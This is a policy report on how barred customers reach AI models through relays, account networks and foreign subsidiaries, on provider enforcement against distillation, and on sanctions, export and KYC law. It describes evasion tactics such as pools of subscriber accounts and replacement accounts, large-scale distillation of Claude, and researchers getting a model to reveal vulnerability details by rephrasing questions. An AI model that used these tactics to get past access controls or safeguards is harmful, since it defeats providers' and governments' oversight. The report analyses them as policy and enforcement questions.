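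Anthropic needed different information to block each of these routes. It could have excluded Ant's Singapore entity by finding out who owned it, and the owner is a well-known company. Ownership records would not have helped with ByteDance, because each engineer appeared to be a private subscriber. Anthropic needed to know where each engineer was and who employed them, and the employer showed up only in ByteDance's expense claims. On Azure, Microsoft had the identity records, so Anthropic depended on Microsoft to notice that a customer had a barred owner.

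According to the same report, these practices did not break American or Chinese law. If that is right, the companies risked losing their accounts but not being prosecuted, and ByteDance could presumably replace a closed subscription by paying for another month.

Anthropic replied that it bans such accounts using continually improving detection systems and help from its partners. It reportedly checks the time zone on a user's computer, among other signs. This can expose a user who claims to be in California but whose computer is set to Chinese time. It is much less useful for detecting a company like Ant, because Singapore and China keep the same time.

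### The relay market

Unauthorised relays serve people who can't open an account, don't want to give their names, or want a lower price. Some of their customers are AI laboratories, and many are probably ordinary programmers.

Huxiu reports that some relays charge between 5% and 30% of the official price. A relay that bought $100 of access at the official rate and sold it for $30 would lose $70, and no plausible bulk discount would cover the difference. These relays must have a cheaper source of access or deliver something other than what they advertise. Huxiu says some of the cheap supply comes from pools of accounts. Anthropic's Usage Policy singles out services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and it bans stolen and fraudulent payment methods.

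There is no reliable figure for the size of the whole market, but single services can be large. Huxiu reports that b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, passed two million users less than six months after it opened. On its busiest day it handled 18.69 billion tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text. That is an average of about 9,000 tokens per user, or roughly a dozen pages, though a few heavy users probably accounted for much of the total. Customers sign in with a blockchain account and can pay anonymously.

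Huxiu argues that b.ai's service conflicts with OpenAI's new approval rule because an operator that doesn't know its customers will struggle to investigate them. Huxiu thinks b.ai must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. It does not accuse b.ai of using fraudulent accounts.

The article also claims that OpenAI could easily shut down the relays but tolerates them because they are useful, for example because they reach customers OpenAI finds hard to serve and could warn it of distillation. The approval rule suggests that OpenAI wants to keep some intermediaries. But it is doubtful that OpenAI could easily remove the rest, because Anthropic has encountered networks that replace each banned account with another.

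### What the relays deliver

Buyers cannot be sure that a relay sends their prompts to the model they paid for. An operator can charge for an expensive model, secretly substitute a cheaper one and keep the difference, while the buyer sees only plausible-looking text.

Testers can check whether a relay provides the model it claims to by giving the relay and the official service the same questions and comparing the scores. They can also use fingerprinting, which looks for patterns in the answers that distinguish one model from another. Huxiu cites an audit that used both methods. The relays scored up to 47.21% lower than the official service, and 45.83% of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the model's identity.

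The first figure is the worst result, so it is weak evidence about a typical relay. The second suggests that substitution is common, but the sample may have been small, since 11 failures in 24 tests would give 45.83%. A failed fingerprint test also doesn't prove fraud, because a relay might add its own instructions to each prompt or shorten long prompts to save money, and either could change a genuine model's answers.

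It is hard to estimate how many barred users get through, because relays sometimes substitute a different model for the one requested. A relay's traffic therefore overstates barred users' access to the real model. A laboratory that buys answers for training may likewise be copying a weaker model than it thinks. Buyers also expose their prompts to an operator they know little about, and those who used the relay to break a provider's rules would find it hard to complain to the provider.

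### Revenue from customers in breach

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the best available indication of the overall scale of the problem. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate counts revenue from these customers before Anthropic restricted or closed their accounts.

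EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the period as $33.242 billion. At 5% to 7% of that total, the customers in breach brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. That is far more than the "low hundreds of millions" that the executive associated with the ownership rule in 2025, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had also grown to 12 times that of a year earlier.

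The percentage covers every kind of breach of the usage policies or commercial terms. A spammer in the United States would count, as would a company that resold access without permission or a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Anthropic did not identify the customers or break down the total by type of breach, so readers can't tell what share came from barred regions.

The estimate could understate or overstate rule-breaking. It leaves out customers Anthropic has not caught, and Anthropic acknowledged that better monitoring may reveal activity it had missed. But the estimate measures revenue from customers, and a customer that breaks the rules may also do plenty of legitimate work. If a reseller with a thousand law-abiding clients let in one barred company, the other clients' spending might be counted too.

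### Is enforcement getting better?

Anthropic can reasonably argue that it enforces its terms. It has built classifiers that detect distillation and tools that detect coordinated accounts, and it shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. In August and September 2026, Anthropic expanded its systems for finding violations and restricting customers, and it expects the share of its revenue that comes from customers who break its terms to shrink.

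The MiniMax case also shows that a provider can detect a violation without preventing it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By the time Anthropic published its findings, MiniMax had obtained more than 13 million answers, which closing the accounts could not recover.

In its share filing, Anthropic also warns that finding and responding to breaches can take time, and that users may evade the safeguards or return through replacement accounts, EconoTimes reports. Zhou notes that the company admits its export-control compliance measures have not always been effective and that third parties have got round them. This admission describes past failures, whereas companies often list hypothetical risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

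Anthropic's figures may not show how well its terms keep barred users out, even when it updates them. Suppose customers in breach account for 10% of revenue and the company detects half of them, by value. It will report 5%. If it then cuts the true share to 7% but learns to detect 80% of what remains, it will report 5.6%, a higher figure despite better enforcement. A fall in the figure could likewise mean that customers in breach had become better at hiding.

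Counts of banned accounts have a similar weakness. If Anthropic closed every account in the largest relay network it described, it could report more than 20,000 bans, but the single operator behind them might return with new accounts the following week. It would be more useful to know how long Anthropic takes to close a fraudulent account and how many answers the account collects by then. The share of bans that Anthropic reverses on appeal would help to show how much the stricter approach harms innocent users, though some of them will never appeal.

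### Does lax enforcement pay?

Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so it can book a sale before it discovers a breach, which gives it a financial reason to look for breaches slowly. The $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in revenue from customers who breached its terms is large compared with its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, and the company was preparing to sell shares to investors who care about growth. It told those investors that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue and growth.

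Anthropic nevertheless expanded enforcement just before it filed to sell shares, and had earlier accepted the cost of the ownership rule. Serving fewer customers also saves money. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic buys more expensive short-term computing capacity when demand exceeds the capacity it arranged in advance. When capacity is short, Anthropic can use the machines freed by a ban to serve other paying customers, so it loses less than the banned account's full revenue.

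A provider's incentive to enforce its terms also depends on the kind of breach. A relay that shares cheap subscriptions among many buyers uses a lot of computing power for little money and undercuts the official price, so the provider has a strong commercial reason to close it. It has a similar reason to block a rival that distils its model and then competes for its customers. Anthropic has the least commercial reason to act against the customers its ownership rule was written to exclude, such as a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that pays full price, on time, to summarise invoices. That subsidiary costs Anthropic nothing beyond the normal cost of service, and the harm Anthropic fears from it, such as pressure from the Chinese government on the parent company, would fall mostly on other people.

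## What does the law already require?

No law in the United States, the European Union or China places a general KYC duty on companies that sell model access. The KYC rules that American banks follow apply only to financial institutions, and a 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers has not been finalized. So usually only Anthropic's own terms stop it from selling to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

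Several narrower laws depend on who the user is. American sanctions bar companies from serving certain people and places, and American export controls restrict who may use advanced chips. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, and vetting users is one way to do so. China requires many online services to verify their users' real identities.

### American sanctions

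The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. It also bans most trade with a few places, such as North Korea. These bans cover services as well as goods, so an American company that sells model access to a listed person breaks the law.

Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know whom it was serving. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. Only wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

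OFAC also treats a firm as sanctioned if listed persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. It applies this test to each company in the ownership chain in turn. If a sanctioned parent owns 60% of a Dubai holding company that owns 60% of a Singapore firm, OFAC treats both companies as sanctioned, even though the parent's indirect stake in the Singapore firm is only 36%. Unlike Anthropic's terms, the rule does not cover a firm that a listed person controls with a stake below 50%.

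OFAC expects companies to match their checks to their risks but does not tell them which checks to run. It reduces penalties for companies that made a serious effort. Two of its settlements involved users who were another company's customers.

OFAC, which enforces US sanctions, counted 2,102 apparent violations by BitPay, an American company that processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants. BitPay paid $507,375 in 2021, or about $240 per apparent violation. It had screened the merchants, who were its direct customers, but not the people buying from them. Some of those buyers appeared to be in places such as Iran and North Korea, and BitPay had their IP addresses.

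Microsoft paid OFAC nearly $3 million in 2023, partly over software it had sold through resellers in Russia. Some of the final customers were sanctioned, and OFAC held Microsoft responsible for those sales even where the resellers had not given it complete or accurate information about the customers.

OFAC could reason the same way about a model provider. If a gateway in Malaysia serves a sanctioned North Korean company, Anthropic may be liable for the service even though it sees only the gateway's account. A provider that receives end users' locations but never screens them would be in a similar position to BitPay. Providers therefore have a reason to want information from intermediaries, although the penalties in these two cases were small for companies of that size.

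AI model providers probably can't rely on the exemption in American sanctions law for "informational materials", such as books and films. OFAC's regulations generally exclude material that did not fully exist at the time of the transaction, and a model generates its answer after the customer asks.

Sanctions cover only a small part of what Anthropic's terms forbid. The United States has sanctioned particular Chinese companies and individuals, but it does not ban services to China as a whole. A Chinese company that is not on a sanctions list and has no sanctioned owners can lawfully buy many American services.

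### The export rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs a separate system of export controls. These traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. Chinese companies could therefore rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre even when they could not have imported those chips into China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. Those foreign companies are the ones that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

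At first the chip seller needs the licence, but the duty can later pass to the data centre operator. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents them to ByteDance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, explains that such a change of use needs a licence even if the operator took no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

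The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

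A customer can't avoid the threshold just by renting 400 H100s in each of two buildings. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them. But two unconnected operators that each rent out 400 H100s might both stay below the threshold.

The headquarters test resembles the ownership test in Anthropic's terms, but the two can give different results. Ant's Singapore entity falls under both because its parent is in China. A Singapore firm whose majority owner is one investor in Shanghai has no parent company there, so it appears to fall outside the licence requirement, although Anthropic's terms exclude it. The data centre must still look into the investor, because the rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.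 If the investor runs the firm from Shanghai, the firm's headquarters may be there too.

This is the closest American law comes to a KYC duty in the AI industry. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) summarises it as a requirement for overseas data centres that serve companies in these countries to identify their end users. The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", so it is narrower than sanctions law, which imposes strict liability. But in export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and the authorities can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An operator therefore gets little protection from never asking who owns its largest customer.

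The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Amazon could therefore keep supplying its Singapore data centres, subject to the rule's other restrictions.

### Does the rule cover answers from a model?

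Suppose a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore sends prompts to Claude, which runs in a data centre there. The firm rents no chips, but chips process its prompts. The export rule covers model access only if this counts as "direct or indirect access" to computing power.

Some of the rule's language is broad enough to cover running a finished model for a Chinese company. It covers computing power provided "to or for" a company, and the bureau says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models. A data centre runs a model each time the model answers a prompt. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. That exemption would be unnecessary if the rule never applied to running finished software for a Chinese company.

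However, that exemption is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company such as ByteDance might run its own recommender on rented chips. The company would then control the chips, unlike a person who sends prompts to Claude. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also describes the rule's subject as access to chips and servers.

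The bureau's past practice also favours the narrow reading. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert, the bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. The bureau also held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, provided that they can't download the software and don't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. Using Claude through an API fits that description well. Wiley concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" this position without overturning it.

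The narrow reading is probably right for ordinary prompts. It is less clearly right when a Chinese-owned company pays a cloud platform to reserve a large block of machines for its own use of a model, because that looks more like renting chips. Requests answered in the United States raise less doubt, since the restriction concerns chips in overseas data centres.

Even under the broad reading, few customers would reach the threshold if the bureau counted only the capacity their prompts occupied. MiniMax collected more than 13 million answers from Claude. If each answer took 2,000 tokens and the campaign lasted three months, Claude had to produce about 3,300 tokens per second. That would take three or four H100s at 1,000 tokens per second each, or 33 at 100 tokens per second each. A distillation campaign that Anthropic considers a serious threat would therefore reach less than 5% of the threshold.

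Another part of export law can apply to model access even when nothing is exported. Americans may not knowingly support certain foreign weapons programmes or military-intelligence users without a licence, and support includes providing a service. This duty depends on what the provider knows. If Anthropic learned that a Chinese military-intelligence unit was using Claude through a reseller, it could not safely keep providing access by arguing that it had exported nothing.

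### The end of the control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days, added a control on exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The control would have affected a provider such as Anthropic when it placed a copy of Claude in a foreign data centre, but an API customer never receives the weights.

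The 2025 rule also gave cloud companies a reason to question customers who trained models on their machines. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised that, in some cases, a cloud company should ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model, and apply for a licence if necessary. Otherwise it risked aiding a violation.

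The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and a November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the bureau also deleted the definition of "model weights" from its regulations. The repeal makes it easier for providers to place their models in data centres abroad, but it does not affect people who only send prompts.

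### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The general rules barely cover access to models, but the Commerce Department had already shown that it could restrict a particular model at very short notice. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced it was taking Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline because the department had barred foreign nationals from using them.

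The export-control analyst Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter and podcast, that the order came as an "is-informed" letter. In such a letter, the bureau tells one company that a particular transaction needs a licence. The company must comply on receipt, and the bureau does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. McGuire said the letter restricted the export of the model, remote access to it or the ability to use it, but some of the details were not public.

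The complaint came from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and sells its models. Media reports that Roytburg cites said Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing their questions, and that the company took this to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them without the rephrasing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the capability as a normal part of any model that can write secure code.

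As reported, the test was nationality, which neither Anthropic's terms nor the November export rule uses. A Canadian engineer at an American insurer in Boston would pass both of those, because she works in the United States for an American company. The June order would have barred her. An American working for Ant in Singapore would have passed the nationality test, but Anthropic's ownership rule excludes his employer. (Export law often treats foreigners with permanent residence in the United States like citizens, but the June reports do not settle whether the letter did.)

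Anthropic could not practically apply such a test across its sales channels because it did not know most of the people who used Claude through its business accounts. To comply, an insurer with a chat tool built on Claude would have had to check the citizenship of every employee who could open it, and app developers would have had to check their users. Withdrawing both models apparently spared cloud platforms and resellers from attempting such checks.

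Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the restriction. Both models later became available again, and Google Cloud's current terms cover all versions of Fable and Mythos. It is unclear from the June reports whether the department withdrew the letter, narrowed it or granted a licence.

The episode makes the repeal of the weights control less important than it seems. The bureau no longer has a standing licence requirement for the weights of advanced models, but it has used an individual letter to restrict who could use one of those models. A provider that receives another such letter and cannot tell its users apart may likewise have to shut off everyone.

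### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require model providers to identify their users. It does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

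The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It gives releasing a model in stages as an example of a safety measure, for instance by "limiting API access to vetted users" at first. It does not define vetting or list the documents a provider should ask for. A provider that signs the code can choose other measures, such as filtering dangerous prompts, if they reduce the risk enough.

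The Act also requires providers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models. It must explain what the model can and cannot do and include the provider's acceptable-use policy. Under the code, a provider normally has 14 days to answer an app developer's request for further information. The developer has no matching duty to tell the provider who uses the app. Under the code, providers of systemic-risk models should make it easier for developers and users to report serious incidents, but these reports may describe what went wrong without naming anyone.

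European sanctions come closer to requiring an identity check. In October 2025 the EU banned companies under its jurisdiction from providing AI services to the Russian government or to organisations established in Russia. A French company that sells model access therefore has a legal reason to find out whether a customer is a Moscow bank. But it is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the ban. If a reseller convincingly disguised the bank as a Serbian software firm, the French company would have a defence that American sanctions law does not offer.

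### China

China has the broadest identity rules of the three, although they apply to online services in general. Its Cybersecurity Law requires services on which people publish information or send messages to collect users' real identities and refuse anyone who doesn't provide theirs. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extend this to software that generates text, images or sound. The provider must verify users through a phone number, an identity-card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish.

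The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, also require providers to sign agreements with registered users, act against illegal use, keep records of it and report it to the authorities. The draft would have required every provider to collect users' real identities, but the final version dropped this requirement and left the matter to the earlier laws. A service that only answers questions privately may therefore have a weaker legal duty to identify users than one that lets them post the results, although many services ask for a phone number anyway.

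In China, a phone number works as an identity check because phone companies must verify a customer's identity before issuing a number. A chatbot provider that texts a code to a new user relies on that check and may never see an identity card. This is cheap, but it identifies the subscriber, who may have lent or sold the number to the person typing.

The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API. They exempt companies that use generative AI only internally. If a developer builds a public writing app on DeepSeek's model, the developer is also a provider under the measures and has duties towards the app's users. The company that deals with the public is therefore responsible for the identity check, and DeepSeek does not have to identify each of the app's users itself. The real-name rules also do not require providers to find out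 who ultimately owns a business customer or why it wants the model.

### Who must check whom

Some of these laws require companies to check their customers, while others only punish a company for serving a prohibited customer. The maximum US penalties are the 2025 amounts.

| Law | Who has the duty | Whom they must check, and for what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sanctions | American companies, including model providers, cloud companies and resellers | Anyone they serve, for links to sanctioned people, firms or places; no set method | Civil: $377,700 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. Wilful violations: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
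| American export rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | Data-centre customers, for their headquarters, ultimate parent and ownership | Civil: $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. Wilful violations: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| American limits on support for weapons and military intelligence | American people and companies | No set check, but they may not knowingly support a prohibited user or purpose | Same as for the export rule |
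| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | No required identity check; vetting users is one way to reduce risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU sanctions on Russia | Companies under EU jurisdiction | Customers, for whether they are the Russian government or established in Russia | Set by each member state |
| Chinese real-name rules | Online services in China, including AI services that let users publish | Users, for their real identity | Orders to correct the fault, fines, suspension or loss of licence |

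## What new duties have been proposed?

The most detailed American plan for customer checks in the technology industry covers cloud companies, but the Commerce Department has left it unfinished since 2024. Proposals from 2026 respond to distillation. They mostly target the companies that copy American models, and they let model providers decide how carefully to check their own customers.

### The 2024 cloud proposal

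On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, attacking American targets and moving to new servers before investigators caught up. Foreign resellers made them harder to trace because some kept no record of who their customers were. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI added duties covering foreign resellers and the training of powerful models.

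The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combines both orders in one draft regulation. It covers "infrastructure as a service", the rental of processing, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. A typical customer would be a Vietnamese games company that rents an Amazon server to host its game.

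Under the draft, each cloud company must write a customer identification programme that sets out how it will collect, verify and store customers' details. It must collect at least a name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access or manage the account. It must collect these details from every customer but verify them only for foreign customers. The bureau left out national identity numbers because public comments convinced it that checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary.

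Companies may verify people with or without documents, as long as they form a "reasonable belief" about each foreign customer's true identity. The programme must also set out when the company will refuse an account, watch it more closely or close it after a failed check, and how a genuine customer can get a mistake corrected. Every year the company must tell Commerce how often it failed to verify a foreign customer.

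The draft borrows heavily from banking, with some differences:

| | American bank rule | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the company verifies | All customers | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners |
| Government identity number | Required | Not required |
| Owners who count | Anyone with 25% or more | Anyone with 25% or more |
| Managers who count | One person with significant responsibility | Everyone with "substantial control" |
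| How long the company keeps records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the last use or closure |
| Customers of an intermediary | The bank generally need not identify them | The reseller must identify them |

The ownership test, like the banks' version, counts only individuals, so a cloud company could comply without recording that a Singapore firm has a Chinese parent. It might still have to verify the identities of the parent's executives in China, depending on what "substantial control" means, and the bureau asked for comments on that definition. Even if the cloud company discovered the parent, it could keep serving the firm, because the draft doesn't require it to turn away customers for being Chinese.

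### Resellers, training reports and cut-offs

The draft treats American resellers as cloud companies and would require them to have identification programmes, though they could adopt their supplier's. Commerce would regulate foreign resellers through their American suppliers. Amazon, for example, could supply a firm in Kuala Lumpur that resells its servers only while the firm ran a programme that met the American standards. Amazon would have to send Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that the firm was not following the programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

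Model providers already impose rules on resellers through flow-down clauses, but a provider can choose not to enforce its contracts. Under the draft, Amazon could face a penalty for keeping a careless reseller.

A cloud company would also have to report to Commerce when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could let that customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would disclose the training run and give the customer's contact and payment details. Foreign resellers would send the same information to their American supplier, which would pass it on to Commerce. The bureau planned to announce later which models counted. "Knowledge" means roughly what it does in export law, so a company could not escape the duty by deliberately not looking.

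Finally, the draft would let the Commerce Secretary impose "special measures" that cut customers off or set conditions on their accounts. A measure could apply to a particular foreign person, or to everyone in a country where many people use American cloud services for malicious activity or resell them to those who do. The Secretary would first have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. The decision would take effect 30 days after publication. A hacker could easily open another account under a new name in that time, though a reseller with an office and a reputation would find it harder to disappear.

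### Would the proposal cover model access?

The draft probably would not cover a company that sells only API access to AI models. It covers services on which customers can run software that "is not predefined". Someone who sends prompts to Claude through Anthropic's API can't install an operating system or their own application on the machine that runs the model, because Anthropic chose the software in advance.

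However, the bureau reads its definition broadly. It lists content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, as infrastructure, even though they don't ordinarily let customers run whatever they like. It might therefore count a model too. Some model services can now write a program and run it in a temporary workspace, which comes closer to renting a server.

Cloud marketplaces differ because a Bedrock customer needs an AWS account, which can also be used to rent servers. AWS would therefore probably have to verify a foreign customer who only wanted Claude, as would Google and Microsoft on their platforms. If the same customer bought directly from Anthropic, they would face only the checks that Anthropic chose to make.

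The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would also leave most end users unidentified, even on Bedrock, because it defines a customer as whoever contracts with the cloud company for an account. If an American insurer gives 40,000 staff a chat tool built on Bedrock, the insurer is the customer. AWS would collect the insurer's details but would not have to verify them unless the insurer had a foreign beneficial owner, and it would not have to identify the staff.

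### What the industry objected to

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, asked the Commerce Department in its comments to withdraw the proposal.

The coalition complained that "software that is not predefined" could describe almost anything people put on the internet, so a hosting company might have to identify everyone who wanted to start a blog. That reading is strained, since most bloggers upload text and pictures rather than programs. But the coalition is right that the bureau's examples don't fit its definition. The bureau wants to cover "proxy services", for example, which might include virtual private networks, even though these only relay a customer's traffic. According to the coalition, the bureau's low estimate was that the rule would affect 25 companies, while the census category that best fits the definition contains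 more than 17,000.

The coalition also argued that companies could not tell how much checking was enough, although each violation might cost them up to $250,000. Banks have similarly flexible standards, but they also have detailed official guidance, such as FinCEN's answers to common questions. The problem is clearest with customers who say they are American. In its introduction to the draft, the bureau says that companies need not verify Americans, but the regulation itself, as the coalition quotes it, exempts an account from the remaining rules only if the company "verifies" that the customer and all the beneficial owners are American.

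Companies would therefore have to either check every customer, which is far more work than the bureau described, or trust customers to state their location truthfully, which would let a hacker in Minsk avoid verification by entering an Ohio address. The coalition has the stronger argument on this point, and the bureau seems to have seen the problem, because it asked whether the required details would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from others.

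The coalition's argument is less convincing about companies that never deal with the customer. The owner of the servers may not know who the end user is, because the reseller signs the contract, takes the payment and guards its customer list as a valuable asset. The draft makes each reseller identify its own customers, and the supplier mainly needs to see the reseller's procedures, although the coalition feared it would need the customer lists too. The reseller could keep its list to itself, with two exceptions. Reports on AI training would pass names up the chain, and the supplier would need to find out when an American customer resold part of an account to a foreigner, because the exemption for Americans ends there.

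Another objection to the training reports was that cloud companies generally can't see what their customers compute. A company may know that somebody has rented a thousand chips for three months without knowing whether they are training a chatbot or forecasting the weather. This is less of a problem for model access, because whoever runs the model has to process every prompt.

The coalition contrasted the bureau's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check with a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. If those figures applied to cloud companies, a check would cost between 13 and 115 times what the bureau assumed. However, the survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and a global bank's review of a client probably covers much more than the identity of somebody renting a server. One coalition member estimated that a small company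 would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme, which may be a better guide.

The coalition also doubted that the checks would stop anyone. The Record reported that cloud companies made the same argument, expecting skilled hackers to get past the checks with fake identities. The coalition's main evidence was a 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. But the committee was assessing checks that collected national identification information, which the 2024 draft does not require. It also said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of ways to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones, so its conclusion was a judgement.

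*Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that America's allies had announced no similar requirements, so foreign customers might move to cloud companies elsewhere.

### A proposal in limbo

The proposal appears to be dormant as of December 2026. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, still listed it as "processing consultation". A 2026 summary of Commerce's regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list it among either the pending or the withdrawn rules, but this is only weak evidence because the summary concentrates on international trade.

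Part of the draft also lost its legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. That order contained the instructions to require training reports and to make suppliers police their foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order apparently still stands, so Commerce could finalize the requirement to check foreign customers' identities. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security has turned to export law with its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

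### The response to distillation

The 2026 proposals followed the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. In April the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that treats foreign distillation as a threat to national security. According to a Taipei news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the memorandum also describes existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as too weak to address copying on this scale. A White House memorandum guides federal agencies and can't by itself require Anthropic to verify its customers' identities.

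In July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). But by mid-October the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

The main bill in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on 15 April. As introduced, it would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that have copied closed American models and those that have supplied the fraudulent accounts used to do so. The department would then publish the copiers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

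Offenders could face two punishments. A government committee would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that generally need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns of early 2026 could not trigger it. The President could also freeze an offender's American property and ban dealings with it, including for past attacks.

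The bill does not require model providers to identify anyone. They may share information about attacks with Commerce, which would publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks, but the bill would not require providers to follow it. The bill's sanctions could still lead providers to check their customers more. If the President banned dealings with MiniMax, for example, the government could penalise Anthropic for serving it, even unknowingly.

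The bill also defines unauthorised relays, which it calls "fraudulent account network providers", as foreign entities that knowingly supply accounts so that companies of concern, such as those based in China or Russia, can get around a model's location restrictions. This definition excludes a relay run from California, because it is not foreign. It may also miss a relay that serves a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, because the relay helps it evade Anthropic's ownership rule, which a court might not regard as a location restriction. The bill exempts services that merely disguise people's locations so that they can speak freely online, which should protect many virtual private networks.

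Critics cited by 何 think the bill defines an attack too broadly. The definition covers anyone who copies a model's abilities by bypassing its access controls or using false credentials, and anyone who breaks terms of service that forbid training other models on the model's answers. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. The critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying.

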